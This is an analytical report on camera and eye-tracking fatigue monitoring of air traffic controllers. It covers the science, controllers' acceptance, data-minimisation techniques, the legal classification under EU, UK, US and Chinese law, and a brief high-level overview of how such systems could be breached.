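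The evidence that emotions can be read from a face is also poor. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), from a US campaign group that wants emotion recognition banned, cites a review of more than 1,000 studies, which found that people do not reliably express the same emotion with the same facial movements. A controller who frowns at the console could be angry, concentrating or bothered by glare. Unreliable software can still harm a controller if a manager believes the emotion it reports.

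Workload and working habits are much easier to infer. Kuo and colleagues found that, in live operations, controllers' gaze spread narrowed as their rated workload rose. Polishchuk, Schmidt and their co-authors (2022) tested eye measures and sideways head turns as signs of both workload and fatigue in licensed tower controllers. A provider that installed cameras to detect fatigue could therefore use the same data to compare how hard people work, or to identify those whose scanning differs from the standard method. In *Pioneering eye-tracking technology in Air Traffic Control*, Seeing Machines offers both alertness monitoring in live operations and performance feedback.

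### One alarm log and four requests

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) quotes a definition from the US standards institute NIST under which a privacy breach includes cases where "an authorized user accesses data for an other than authorized purpose". Under this definition, a manager with a valid password commits a breach by opening recordings for a purpose that was not authorized.

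Suppose a camera flags a controller at 4:10 a.m. The supervisor arranges a break, and the system stores the controller's name, the time, the score and the supervisor's response. Traffic is unaffected, but four people later ask for the log.

A manager preparing annual appraisals may want to know which staff had the most alarms. The main protection for staff in European aviation is just culture, the principle that they should not be punished for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience. Gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. EU Regulation 376/2014 applies this principle to the reporting of safety occurrences by forbidding employers to penalise staff because of information in an occurrence report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

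On a plain reading, this protection applies to reports that people file, not to a log of automatic alarms. But the regulation requires each organisation to adopt internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and a provider could use those rules to keep alarm logs out of appraisals.

The log could also weaken the protection for people who report themselves. The regulation restrains national authorities from bringing proceedings over inadvertent infringements that they learn of only through a report. If a controller reports dozing off and the log already shows it, the report may no longer be the authorities' only source of that information.

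Next, a doctor reviewing the controller's medical fitness asks for a year of alarm records. This request is harder to refuse because a long log can reveal a sleep disorder even when individual alarms are unreliable. The table applies the hypothetical detector from earlier, which has 80 percent sensitivity, to three controllers who each work 200 duties a year.

| Controller | Duties with critical fatigue | False alarm rate | Expected alarms in a year |
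|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6% | 10% | 28 |
| Untreated sleep disorder | 25% | 10% | 55 |
| Average, but with reflective glasses | 5.6% | 25% | 56 |

The first total would typically vary by about five through chance alone, so the other two controllers clearly stand out. But nobody can tell from the log whether the cause is illness or glasses. A doctor could reasonably offer a sleep test because of the log, but suspending someone's medical certificate because of it would be unfair and would lead everyone else to avoid the camera.

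The third request comes from accident investigators after two aircraft pass too close together. Their claim is the strongest of the four because their purpose is safety. In the Swedish tower project, gaze recordings made for research helped explain a runway conflict that happened during filming.

Finally, prosecutors and injured passengers' lawyers may want the same material. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, prohibits states from releasing investigation records for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. This balancing test does not guarantee secrecy. It gives less protection to a copy kept on the provider's own server, which a court may be able to obtain under national law.

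In court, an alarm 20 minutes before an accident would look damning for the controller, even though about two in three of this detector's alarms are false. But it could also help the controller by showing that the provider knew about the fatigue and sent nobody to take over. The controllers' federation IFATCA stresses in its *Policy review of WC10.3.2 Work and Rest Scheme* (2024) that organisations have a clear responsibility to manage fatigue. Controllers therefore have reason to want a right to see the log, as well as limits on who else can see it.

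### The precedent of background recording

The same argument has already arisen over microphones in control rooms. IFATCA's *Use of Area Voice Recordings in the ATC Environment* (2008) responded to an ICAO recommendation that air traffic units record background conversation and other sounds at controllers' workstations. IFATCA asked ICAO for changes to ensure appropriate use and protect individual rights.

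A later IFATCA working paper recommends a dedicated policy that restricts these recordings to safety investigations, sets agreed retention periods and clarifies who has access and who oversees it. The ICAO recommendation covers only sound. IFATCA's *Ambient Workplace Recording* also concentrates on sound but quotes an older definition of area recording that includes "audio and/or visual" equipment. The limits IFATCA wants for microphones would be a good starting point for cameras.

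Retention periods can grow. A Dutch proposal in ICAO's *Safety Recommendation* (2022) would extend the storage of background recordings from 24 hours to 30 days. This may help investigators when an incident comes to light after the first day, but staff who accepted 24 hours of storage might not have accepted 30 days.

Permitted uses can be broad from the start. FAA's *Section 4. Recorders*, part of the US rules for air traffic facilities, allows recorders to be used "to monitor any position for evaluation, training, or quality control purposes". The section covers voice recorders, not cameras. SkySoft-ATM's *SkyRec Family* advertises a background recorder for identifying operational issues, enhancing training and supporting investigations. A provider that bought it for all these purposes would already exceed the limit IFATCA proposes.

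### What controllers accept

The best evidence on controllers' own views is a French survey, *Air Traffic Controllers’ Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing* (Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues, 2023). It analysed answers from 174 people, 128 of them working controllers and the rest students, trainees and instructors. The respondents rated how acceptable they found various kinds of monitoring, from 0 to 100 percent.

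| Proposal | Median acceptability |
|---|---|
| Only I see my data | 100% |
| Anonymous pool of data to improve tools and interfaces | 65% |
| A superior, colleague or safety investigator can see my data | 0% |
| Remote infrared camera for eye movements | 60% |
| Eye-tracking glasses | 5% |
| Smartwatch for heart rate | 65% |
| Webcam for heart rate | 0% |

A median of zero means that at least half of respondents chose the lowest possible rating. Respondents cared more about who could see the results than about the camera itself, and many would accept a device that monitors their eyes if nobody else received the results.

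Respondents also favoured monitoring to improve ergonomics or safety over monitoring to raise efficiency or manage teams. Among working controllers with no experience of such devices at work, the median for team management was only 35 percent. Support for China's proposal to adjust duty schedules according to fatigue scores would therefore be hard to win in France, even though respondents had mentioned better shift management as a possible benefit.

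Controllers need a medical certificate to work, and some worried that the equipment would reveal a heart condition that could end their careers. This may explain why controllers accepted eye tracking more readily than heart or brain measurements.

Working controllers were also more divided than the medians suggest. On most questions, one group was strongly in favour and another strongly against, and age did not explain the difference. A provider that made cameras compulsory because the median rating looked tolerable would still face determined opposition.

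### What providers and unions say

NATS, the British provider, hopes to move its eye-tracking project into live trials with volunteer controllers. It wants to learn whether bad weather, peak traffic or something else causes strain, and to use the results to decide where to invest, for example in training. The French controllers preferred similar purposes. But NATS also plans a similar project on heart rate, and whether controllers accept it could depend on the device chosen.

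Aviation employers do not all favour cameras. Some states have proposed continuous video recording in passenger cabins and cockpits. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says in *The use of surveillance in civil aviation* (2026) that these proposals raise significant safety, technical and legal issues.

Unions have begun to treat monitoring as a bargaining issue. In *AI Summit for IAM Air Union Leaders*, the lawyer Bonomo trains representatives of US airline workers to ask whether a system identifies, scores or flags members and whether its output can affect discipline, overtime or assignments. If it can, Bonomo advises the union to demand the scoring criteria, the retention policy and the vendor's documents.

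Under the Railway Labor Act, which governs labour relations at US airlines, if the employer is seeking a new right outside the existing agreement, the union can demand bargaining and insist that conditions stay as they are in the meantime. If the employer argues that the agreement already allows the system, the union files a grievance challenging that interpretation. Bonomo advises unions to preserve both positions until it is clear which applies.

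In Bonomo's example, software may label hard braking unsafe, although the driver may have braked to prevent a collision. The training material says, "An alert is the beginning of the investigation." The same caution applies when a camera detects lowered eyelids, because the controller may be reading a flight strip.

### Stress, trust and hidden fatigue

In the French survey, 126 of the 174 respondents (72 percent) expected physiological monitoring to make them feel worse at work, and one expected to feel better. Respondents objected to feeling watched, to uncomfortable equipment and to the lack of trust that monitoring implied. Qualified controllers worried more than the other respondents about confidentiality and management's lack of trust.

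These were predictions, and they may become less negative with experience. The 18 working controllers who had already used such devices at work rated almost every kind of monitoring higher than the others did. For detecting fatigue, their median rating was 80 percent, compared with 70 percent among the others. Using the devices may have reassured them, or those who volunteered to try them may already have liked such devices. They feared reproach no less, with a median of 90 percent compared with 85 percent among the others.

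Of all respondents, 78 percent would accept measurements in a temporary study. That figure may not hold for a permanent system, because a study ends and its results usually go to people who have no say over the participants' jobs.

The University of Essex (2026) asked experts to discuss similar worries about an imagined logistics company that tracked its employees' eyes for signs of fatigue. The experts thought workers might hide their tiredness to avoid trouble, and that constant alerts could make people anxious when they had no control over their schedules. They also doubted that consent at work is free, because people who fear for their jobs may feel unable to refuse. In another University of Essex group, of workers and human-resources staff, most would have opposed the system in its current form. The published summaries of the two discussions share much of their wording, so they are better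 read as a collection of concerns than as two independent findings.

No study seems to have measured controllers' stress or fatigue reports before and after cameras were installed. Such a study would also be hard to interpret, because a drop in reports could mean that controllers were sleeping better or that they had stopped admitting they were tired. To tell which, researchers would need anonymous fatigue ratings collected by someone other than the employer.

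Being open about the purpose may help, and so may giving staff an early benefit. Grzeszczuk and colleagues recommend refining a system in stages before introducing it at work. They point out that gaze maps recorded for fatigue research can also show where a workstation is badly laid out. Moving an awkward screen would give the controller something in return for the data.

### Keeping less data

The simplest way to protect operators' privacy is to process video inside the console and delete each frame once the software has measured the eyelids. If the system keeps only one score a minute, it stores 480 numbers in an eight-hour shift. Each face camera in the Swedish tower project would have recorded about 225 gigabytes of video in the same time.

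If the video is deleted, nobody can review the alarms and reject false ones, and a wrongly flagged controller loses the best evidence in their favour. One compromise is to keep a few seconds of video around each alarm, let the controller see it, and delete it after an agreed number of days.

Recording fewer frames also limits what others can infer from the video. Four frames a second can be enough to measure PERCLOS while missing most of the rapid eye movement that identifies people. It would also miss most details of blinks, so a system that relies on blink duration needs a higher frame rate, which reveals more about the operator.

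If the gaze trace is used only to measure distraction, the provider can store which screen the controller looked at and discard the exact coordinates and calibration data. Lohr's results give some idea of the benefit, since removing the eyeball axis and one eye raised the equal error rate about a hundredfold. Discarding this detail helps protect controllers from being identified by someone searching a large database, but much less by someone who knows that the data came from a team of 20.

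### Altering images and adding noise

Software can also disguise the images it keeps. *Reinforcement learning for the privacy preservation and manipulation of eye tracking data* (2020) describes a method that replaces the texture of the iris, which can identify a person, in images of the eye. A similar approach could replace the whole face with an artificial one that has the same eyelid and head positions. But anyone with the timestamp and the roster could still work out who was sitting there. The provider would also have to check that the artificial eyelids close exactly when the real ones do.

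Adding random noise to gaze coordinates seems simple, but averaging removes much of it. If each reading is off by a typical error s and the errors are independent, the average of n readings is off by about:

s / √n

Suppose the software adds 3 degrees of noise to every reading to hide where a controller is looking, and the controller looks at one aircraft for two seconds. At 60 readings a second, the average of the 120 readings is off by only about 0.27 degrees, which is accurate enough to identify the aircraft. The noise gives even less protection in the long recordings that a control room produces, and *Reinforcement learning for the privacy preservation and manipulation of eye tracking data* acknowledges that it is difficult to protect long recordings and keep them useful.

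Differential privacy gives a more precise guarantee. It adds enough noise that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by no more than a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a count, the average size of the noise is:

b = Δ / ε

Δ is the most that one person can change the count. If a provider publishes how many controllers had at least one alarm in a month, Δ is 1 because each controller is counted at most once, and setting ε to 0.5 gives an average error of 2. That error hardly matters for a centre where 120 of 400 controllers had alarms, but for a team where 6 of 20 did, the published figure could easily be 4 or 8.

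The guarantee also weakens with each new report. After 12 monthly reports, the values of ε add up to 6, and the limit on what the reports can reveal about one person loosens from a factor of 1.6 to about 400. A provider could publish less often or add more noise, but either would make the figures less useful for planning shifts.

### Averages, scores and private alarms

Averages and totals can reveal one person's record if no random noise is added to them. If a team of 20 had 30 alarms and the 19 members with a radar qualification had 22, the remaining person had 8. When one person works the night shift, as at Brisbane, the shift's average is that person's record. The Essex participants supported sharing combined data through trade unions, which would keep individual records away from managers, but the unions would still have to withhold figures for very small groups.

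Even a score alone can reveal something about life outside work. High scores every Monday might come from weekend caring duties, and a sudden rise that lasts for months might come from a new baby or an illness. The Essex groups warned that using such data in employment decisions could lead to indirect discrimination. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting individual scores after each shift, but then it could not spot a sleep disorder that developed over a year.

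The French respondents liked it best when only the controller could see the results. This works well for gradual fatigue, because the controller can ask for a break without explaining why, but badly when a controller has fallen asleep and doesn't wake up. The system could alert the supervisor only if the controller failed to respond to a sleep alarm within, say, ten seconds, and otherwise store nothing under the controller's name. Most controllers would then never have an alarm that anyone else could see, but the supervisor would lose the chance to relieve someone who was struggling and chose not to ask for a break.

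## How data-protection and AI law classify fatigue cameras

A camera that wakes a controller and stores nothing raises far fewer legal problems than an identical camera whose scores reach the personnel office. Suppose a European air traffic provider installs the same camera at every console. The provider could use it as a private alarm, which warns only the controller; as a roster log, which sends each controller's alarms to the safety department so that it can improve the shifts; or to produce an appraisal score, which counts towards the annual review that affects pay and promotion.

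Two EU laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. Both laws use terms that have other meanings in air traffic control. The AI Act calls the company that supplies a system its "provider", and the GDPR calls the organisation that decides how to use the data the "controller". Here, "maker" means the company that supplies the system, "employer" means the air traffic service provider, and "controller" means an air traffic controller.

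### Fatigue is not an emotion

The AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban covers systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* justify the ban on the grounds that the science behind reading emotions is weak and that workers and students are in a poor position to object.

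The ban doesn't cover fatigue detection. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, classes fatigue, like pain, as a physical state and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It doesn't mention controllers, but the same reasoning applies to them. As long as the software infers only fatigue, the ban doesn't apply to any of the three uses of the camera, including the appraisal score. The employer's purpose does matter under other parts of the Act.

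The legal position changes if the maker adds a reading of stress or mood. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, points out that fatigue and emotion are hard to tell apart, because both show in the face and software can mistake one for the other. Boredom is especially difficult to separate from fatigue in control rooms, where monotony makes people sleepy. The Commission's guidelines on the ban mention monitoring the "emotions or boredom of employees" as one application of emotion recognition. That passage describes the technology and does not set a legal test, but a maker that relabelled its drowsiness score "boredom" would risk having its system treated as emotion recognition, even if the measurements stayed the same.

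The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress or burnout from the safety exception. The Commission wants the exception limited to what is strictly necessary to protect life and health, with limits on how long the system runs and whom it covers. The employer may not reuse the data for anything else. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also concludes that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains illegal. A tool that detected panic during an emergency and called a colleague to help would have a stronger case for the exception, but it would still count as high-risk, and the employer would have to tell controllers about it.

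Lawyers disagree about the edges of the ban in ways that could matter for gaze tracking:

- **Intentions.** Software might infer from a controller's gaze that they are about to turn an aircraft. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission extends the ban to intentions, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording of the ban leaves them out.
- **Biometric data.** The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The AI Act's definition does not require that the data can identify anyone, so it would include most measurements of a face. But Recital 14 ties the term to the GDPR, whose definition does require this. On the narrower reading, a stress monitor that could not identify people would escape the ban.
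- **Secondary functions.** It is also unclear whether the ban reaches a product that infers emotions only as a sideline, such as a fatigue camera with an optional mood display.

### When safety monitoring becomes high-risk

Unlike the banned practices, high-risk systems are legal under the AI Act but must meet demanding requirements. Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. Point 4(b), on employment, covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or inform decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of work.

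The Commission published its interpretation on 19 May 2026 as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Public consultation ran until 23 June, according to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* by the consultancy Management Solutions. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final text will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge.

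Paragraph 277 of the draft excludes systems "deployed purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons" from point 4(b). Under footnote 56, a system that measures fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk when the employer uses the measurements to monitor or evaluate performance, but not when the use is purely medical or safety-related.

The private alarm is the easiest case. It qualifies under paragraph 277 and also under paragraph 278, where the European Commission exempts systems that help workers do their jobs without pressing them to produce more, provided that only the worker receives the alerts. If the camera also notified a supervisor when a controller failed to wake up, it would lose the second exemption and depend on its safety purpose.

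The classification of the appraisal score is almost as clear. It is high-risk because the draft treats appraisals and rankings that feed into employee files as evaluation of performance. The Act exempts systems that perform minor tasks unless they profile people, and scoring an individual's fatigue for a review is profiling. The use would still be high-risk if a manager checked the score, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

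The roster log is harder to classify. Paragraph 277 fits well if the safety department uses the log only to find which shifts produce the most alarms and then changes those shifts for everyone. A supervisor can also bring a break forward with little legal risk, because the Commission regards the timing of breaks within an assigned shift as day-to-day management.

The classification is less clear if a planner takes one controller off nights because of high fatigue scores. Under the draft, a significant change in regular hours is a decision about the terms of work, and if nights pay extra, the controller also loses money. Paragraph 277 can be read two ways. Its last sentence removes safety-only systems from point 4(b), which would include shift allocation. But the paragraph appears under the heading on monitoring and evaluation, so it may not affect the separate rule on allocating tasks by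 personal traits. China's proposal to let fatigue scores change duty schedules would face this uncertainty in Europe. The final guidelines should include an example of such a case.

### Advertised purposes and later changes

Classification depends on the maker's intended use, which the European Commission judges from the sales material as well as the instructions. A product sold for both alertness monitoring and performance feedback, like Seeing Machines' eye tracking, could be high-risk from the start, even if an employer used only the alarm. Feedback given only to a trainee during voluntary training would probably be exempt, but results that count towards promotion would not.

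An employer can also change a camera's classification after buying it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of its maker. An employer that began copying scores from a safety-only camera into appraisals would become responsible for the camera's risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. Few air traffic providers could fulfil these duties for software they did not write. Using one program to measure fatigue and another to rank staff would not avoid them, because under the draft, linked systems are assessed as a whole.

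The high-risk requirements cover much of what buyers should want anyway, including suitable training data, stated accuracy, logs and human oversight. They would also make it harder to ignore the ethnic and gender gaps that Catalink's audit found in driver-monitoring models. Checking for such gaps requires sensitive information about the people in the test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows makers and employers to process this information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and must delete the information once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a also covers systems that are not high-risk, so the maker of a private alarm could use it.

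### Later deadlines and the aviation exception

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national supervision were late. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

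| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on workplace emotion recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as appraisals | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Under a grace period, a maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk camera before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many European air traffic providers are state-owned, and whether a state-owned company is a public authority may depend on its legal form.

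Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a civil aviation product. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. This leaves technical approval with the aviation authorities, which already certify equipment.

Makers of cameras that watch staff probably cannot rely on this exception. Annex I lists the general aviation regulation only as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of drones, so a control-room camera probably falls outside that entry. The exception also covers only systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law. An appraisal score is high-risk because of its effect on an employee, and the aviation exception does not remove employment uses from Annex III.

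Annex III has a separate entry for safety components in critical infrastructure, which covers electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital networks, but not air traffic or railways. A fatigue camera in a power-grid control room would probably still not qualify, because the European Commission requires a safety component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. A camera that wakes an operator does so only indirectly.

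### When a face or a score becomes sensitive data

The GDPR already applies to all three uses, even if the software deletes each frame within a fraction of a second. Employers must meet additional conditions to process its "special categories" of data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone.

Under the GDPR, data about a face are biometric if technical processing makes them capable of uniquely identifying a person. Stricter rules apply to biometric data only if the purpose is to identify somebody. Those rules would cover a camera that recognised each controller's face to load a personal baseline, but not software that measures eyelids without identifying the controller. The baseline could just as well load when the controller logs in, which would avoid the stricter rules.

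Gaze calibration files are harder to classify. Lohr and colleagues showed that such data can identify people, but an employer that stores the files only to keep the tracker accurate isn't using them to identify anyone. If a manager later used a file to find out who had been at a console, the stricter rules would apply.

It is less clear whether a fatigue score is health data, which the GDPR defines as data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. One view is that drowsiness at four in the morning reveals only that the controller is awake when most people sleep. The Court of Justice's broad interpretation of the GDPR's special categories of data supports the opposite view. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even when the medicine might be for somebody else. The first view fits a single alarm better,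 but a year of alarms can point to a sleep disorder, so an employer that keeps such a log would be wise to treat it as health data from the beginning.

### Consent, necessity and cheaper alternatives

Asking controllers to agree does not solve the employer's problem, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, shares the Essex experts' doubts that employees can give it freely. Consent could be valid for a private alarm that each controller can switch off without anyone knowing, but it would have almost no legal value for an appraisal score.

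Employers therefore need another legal basis. A private company can claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of staff, and a public body can rely on a task assigned to it by law. EU rules require air traffic providers to manage controllers' fatigue but not to use cameras, so the legal duty alone is a weak justification for filming. If the scores are health data, the employer also needs one of the GDPR's special grounds for processing such data. The most likely are duties under employment law, with safeguards in national law or a collective agreement, and occupational medicine under professional secrecy.

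Whatever the legal basis, the monitoring must be necessary, which it is not if a less intrusive measure would work as well. Rosters and breaks are the obvious alternatives. Another is a prompt after ten minutes without console input, which could have raised the alarm in the Brisbane case without filming anybody. Such a prompt would not detect a controller who was drowsy but still pressing keys, so an employer would have to show that a camera helps in those cases.

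| Use | What the employer must rule out first | Main weakness in its case |
|---|---|---|
| Private alarm | Inactivity prompts, a second controller at night | Little evidence that camera alarms work for controllers |
| Roster log | Anonymous surveys, roster models, team totals | Improving shifts rarely requires names |
| Appraisal score | Reviewing the controller's actual work | Most alarms may be false, and fatigue often results from the roster |

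The GDPR also allows an employer that collected scores for safety to use them for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the people monitored consent, or a specific law permits it. Using a safety log in appraisals would be very hard to defend, since air traffic controllers accepted the camera on the understanding that it would protect them.

### Automated decisions and impact assessments

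Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An alarm or an early break is not serious enough, but losing a promotion probably is. Having a manager make the final decision does not always avoid the restriction. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A manager who routinely marked down the controllers with the most alarms would be in the same position as a bank that refused loans because of the score.

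Before using the cameras, the employer will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, and the regulators' criteria include systematic monitoring, new technology and the monitoring of people who cannot easily object. In the assessment, the employer must describe the data and the purpose, test whether the monitoring is necessary, and explain how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before starting. A serious assessment of a fatigue camera would include an estimate of the number of false alarms, which few vendors could supply for control rooms.

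National labour law is a further check, and in some countries it may be the strongest. In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents employees, has a say in any device designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German labour courts extend this to any device capable of such monitoring, so even a private alarm could need the council's agreement if it were able to keep a log. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, employers throughout the EU will also have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

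### What regulators did about voice analysis and filmed offices

A 2022 decision about another kind of monitoring indicates how a European regulator might assess a fatigue camera. Hungary's data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse emotions in recorded phone calls. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop the emotional analysis and required a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. The authority ruled this way even though it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so an employer's eyelid measurements may still carry legal risk if they fall outside the biometric category.

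In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company 40,000 euros over its monitoring of staff. The company filmed them constantly, with sound, and said this was to prevent theft. It also ran software that logged employees as inactive when they weren't using a keyboard or mouse. CNIL found the filming excessive and objected to the software because an employee who isn't typing may be in a meeting or on the phone. The company had also failed to carry out an impact assessment.

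Air traffic control has a much stronger reason to monitor alertness than a property company has to film its office. But CNIL's objection to the inactivity software applies almost equally to a camera that mistakes reading for drowsiness.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the AI Act does not apply there, and no equivalent law bans emotion recognition at work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates monitoring mainly through data-protection law. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO advises employers to choose the least intrusive means, tell staff what they collect and why, and avoid relying on consent where workers have no real choice. In 2022 it warned organisations about technology that is supposed to analyse emotions.

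In February 2024, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 leisure-centre workers. Serco had not shown why it could not use cards or fobs, and it had not offered staff a proper alternative. The same reasoning would count against using facial recognition to log controllers in. A fatigue alarm is easier to justify because cards cannot detect microsleeps.

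The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved UK law on automated decisions away from the EU's. It lets organisations make significant automated decisions more freely if they offer safeguards such as human review, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data. Whether a fatigue score counts as health data therefore matters even more in the UK than in the EU.

### Illinois and the driver-camera lawsuits

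The United States has no general federal privacy law for private employers, and the most important state law for face cameras is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private company to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Unlike the GDPR, the Act expressly lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, so employers can comply mostly by giving notice and getting signed releases before scanning begins.

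Truck drivers have sued makers of in-cab cameras under the Act. In *Karling v. Samsara*, a driver alleged that the company's camera had scanned his face without the required release, and in 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Another federal judge let a similar claim proceed that year against the camera maker Lytx and a trucking company. Judges at that stage assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so neither ruling established that the cameras broke the law.

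It is unresolved whether the Act covers fatigue cameras whose scans cannot identify anyone. The Act lists scans of "face geometry" without saying that they must be able to identify someone, so drivers can argue that marking points on a face is enough. Camera makers can cite *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in California held that face data fall under the Act only if they can identify a person, but Illinois courts do not have to follow that decision. A camera that recognises drivers to assign trips to them would be covered on either reading, while there is a reasonable defence for one that only measures eyelids.

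In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, so a driver scanned on 200 working days could have claimed 200,000 dollars for negligence alone. The legislature amended the Act in August 2024 to allow one recovery per person, which would reduce that claim to 1,000 dollars.

The Act would do little for controllers at Chicago's O'Hare airport, because they work for the Federal Aviation Administration and the Act covers only private entities. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a private company that staffs a smaller tower under a federal contract, or to the company that makes the camera. The Act exempts contractors of state and local government but does not mention federal ones. Unionised airline and railway workers face another obstacle, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that airline workers'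 claims under the Act belong in the arbitration system of the Railway Labor Act.

### Federal controllers

Federal controllers have to rely on other laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a notice describing any set of records that it searches by name, and gives people a right to see and correct their own. The Act would normally cover a roster log, but not a private alarm that kept no records. It also lets an agency share records with its own staff who need them for their work, so it would do little to stop the safety department from sharing a controller's records with the controller's manager. The union agreement would probably matter more.

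The US Constitution protects public employees from unreasonable searches, but it has not helped those who worked under visible cameras. In *Vega-Rodriguez v. Puerto Rico Telephone Company* (1997), a quasi-public company continuously filmed security operators as they watched for alarm signals. A federal appeals court ruled that the operators had no reasonable expectation of privacy in an open work area, partly because a supervisor could have watched them in person.

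That case closely resembles the situation in a radar room, but controllers could reply that no supervisor can time a blink to the nearest 20 milliseconds or add up eyelid closure over a year. They could also argue that such measurements amount to a medical examination, which federal disability law lets an agency require of current employees only when it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Staying awake is clearly related to a controller's job, so the FAA would have a good defense for an alarm on duty but a weaker one for a permanent file of scores.

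### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. It covers state bodies as well as companies, so it applies to the public organisations that run the country's air traffic control. The law classes biometric and health information as sensitive. An organisation may process sensitive information only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and protects the information strictly. It must also carry out an impact assessment first.

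Employers may process personal information without consent when it is necessary for managing staff under lawfully adopted work rules or a collective contract, a ground that the GDPR does not spell out in the same way. Lawyers disagree about how this fits with another article, which requires separate consent to process sensitive information. On one reading, that article applies only when the employer relies on consent in the first place, so properly adopted work rules would be enough for a fatigue camera. On the stricter reading, each air traffic controller would have to give separate consent to any processing of sensitive information.

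The law also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and a right to refuse decisions made by software alone. A unit that let software rearrange its shifts based on fatigue scores, as China's paper to ICAO envisages, would need someone with real authority to review the changes. The private alarm would be legally simpler in China too, because it makes no decision about the controller's job and, if it keeps no record, leaves managers no data to reuse.

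## How the monitoring system can be breached, deceived or disabled

Data-protection law limits what an air traffic provider may do with fatigue data, but an intruder will ignore those limits. A monitoring system also brings new cameras, computers and often an outside company into the control room, and any of them can fail or let someone in. ("Provider" here again means the air traffic organisation, and "maker" the company that supplies the cameras.)

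### What an intruder could do at each point

The camera sends images to a processor, usually in or near the console, that measures the operator's eyelids and calculates the score. A network carries the result to a supervisor's display and, in some products, to the maker's cloud servers, which store customers' data.

| Part | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could alter or stop |
|---|---|---|
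| Camera | Live video of the controller and the room behind | The images or the whole video feed |
| Local processor | Video in memory, personal baselines, scores | The threshold, the software, the alarm |
| Network | Any unencrypted video or scores | Messages to the supervisor |
| Maker's cloud | Stored records from many customers | Settings and updates for many rooms at once |
| Supervisor's display | Names, scores and alarms | Which controllers seem to need relief |

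The monitor does not keep aircraft apart, so if it stops and everyone knows, the room is no worse off than before it had cameras. An unnoticed failure is more dangerous. When the earlier hypothetical detector with 80 percent sensitivity is working and raises no alarm, the chance that a controller is critically fatigued is 1.3 percent. If someone has disabled the detector without the supervisor noticing, the chance is 5.6 percent, about four times what the supervisor believes.

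False alarms at many consoles could leave no relief staff available and lead controllers to ignore real warnings. The worst outcome would be for an intruder to reach the traffic-control network through the monitoring system.

### What else the camera records

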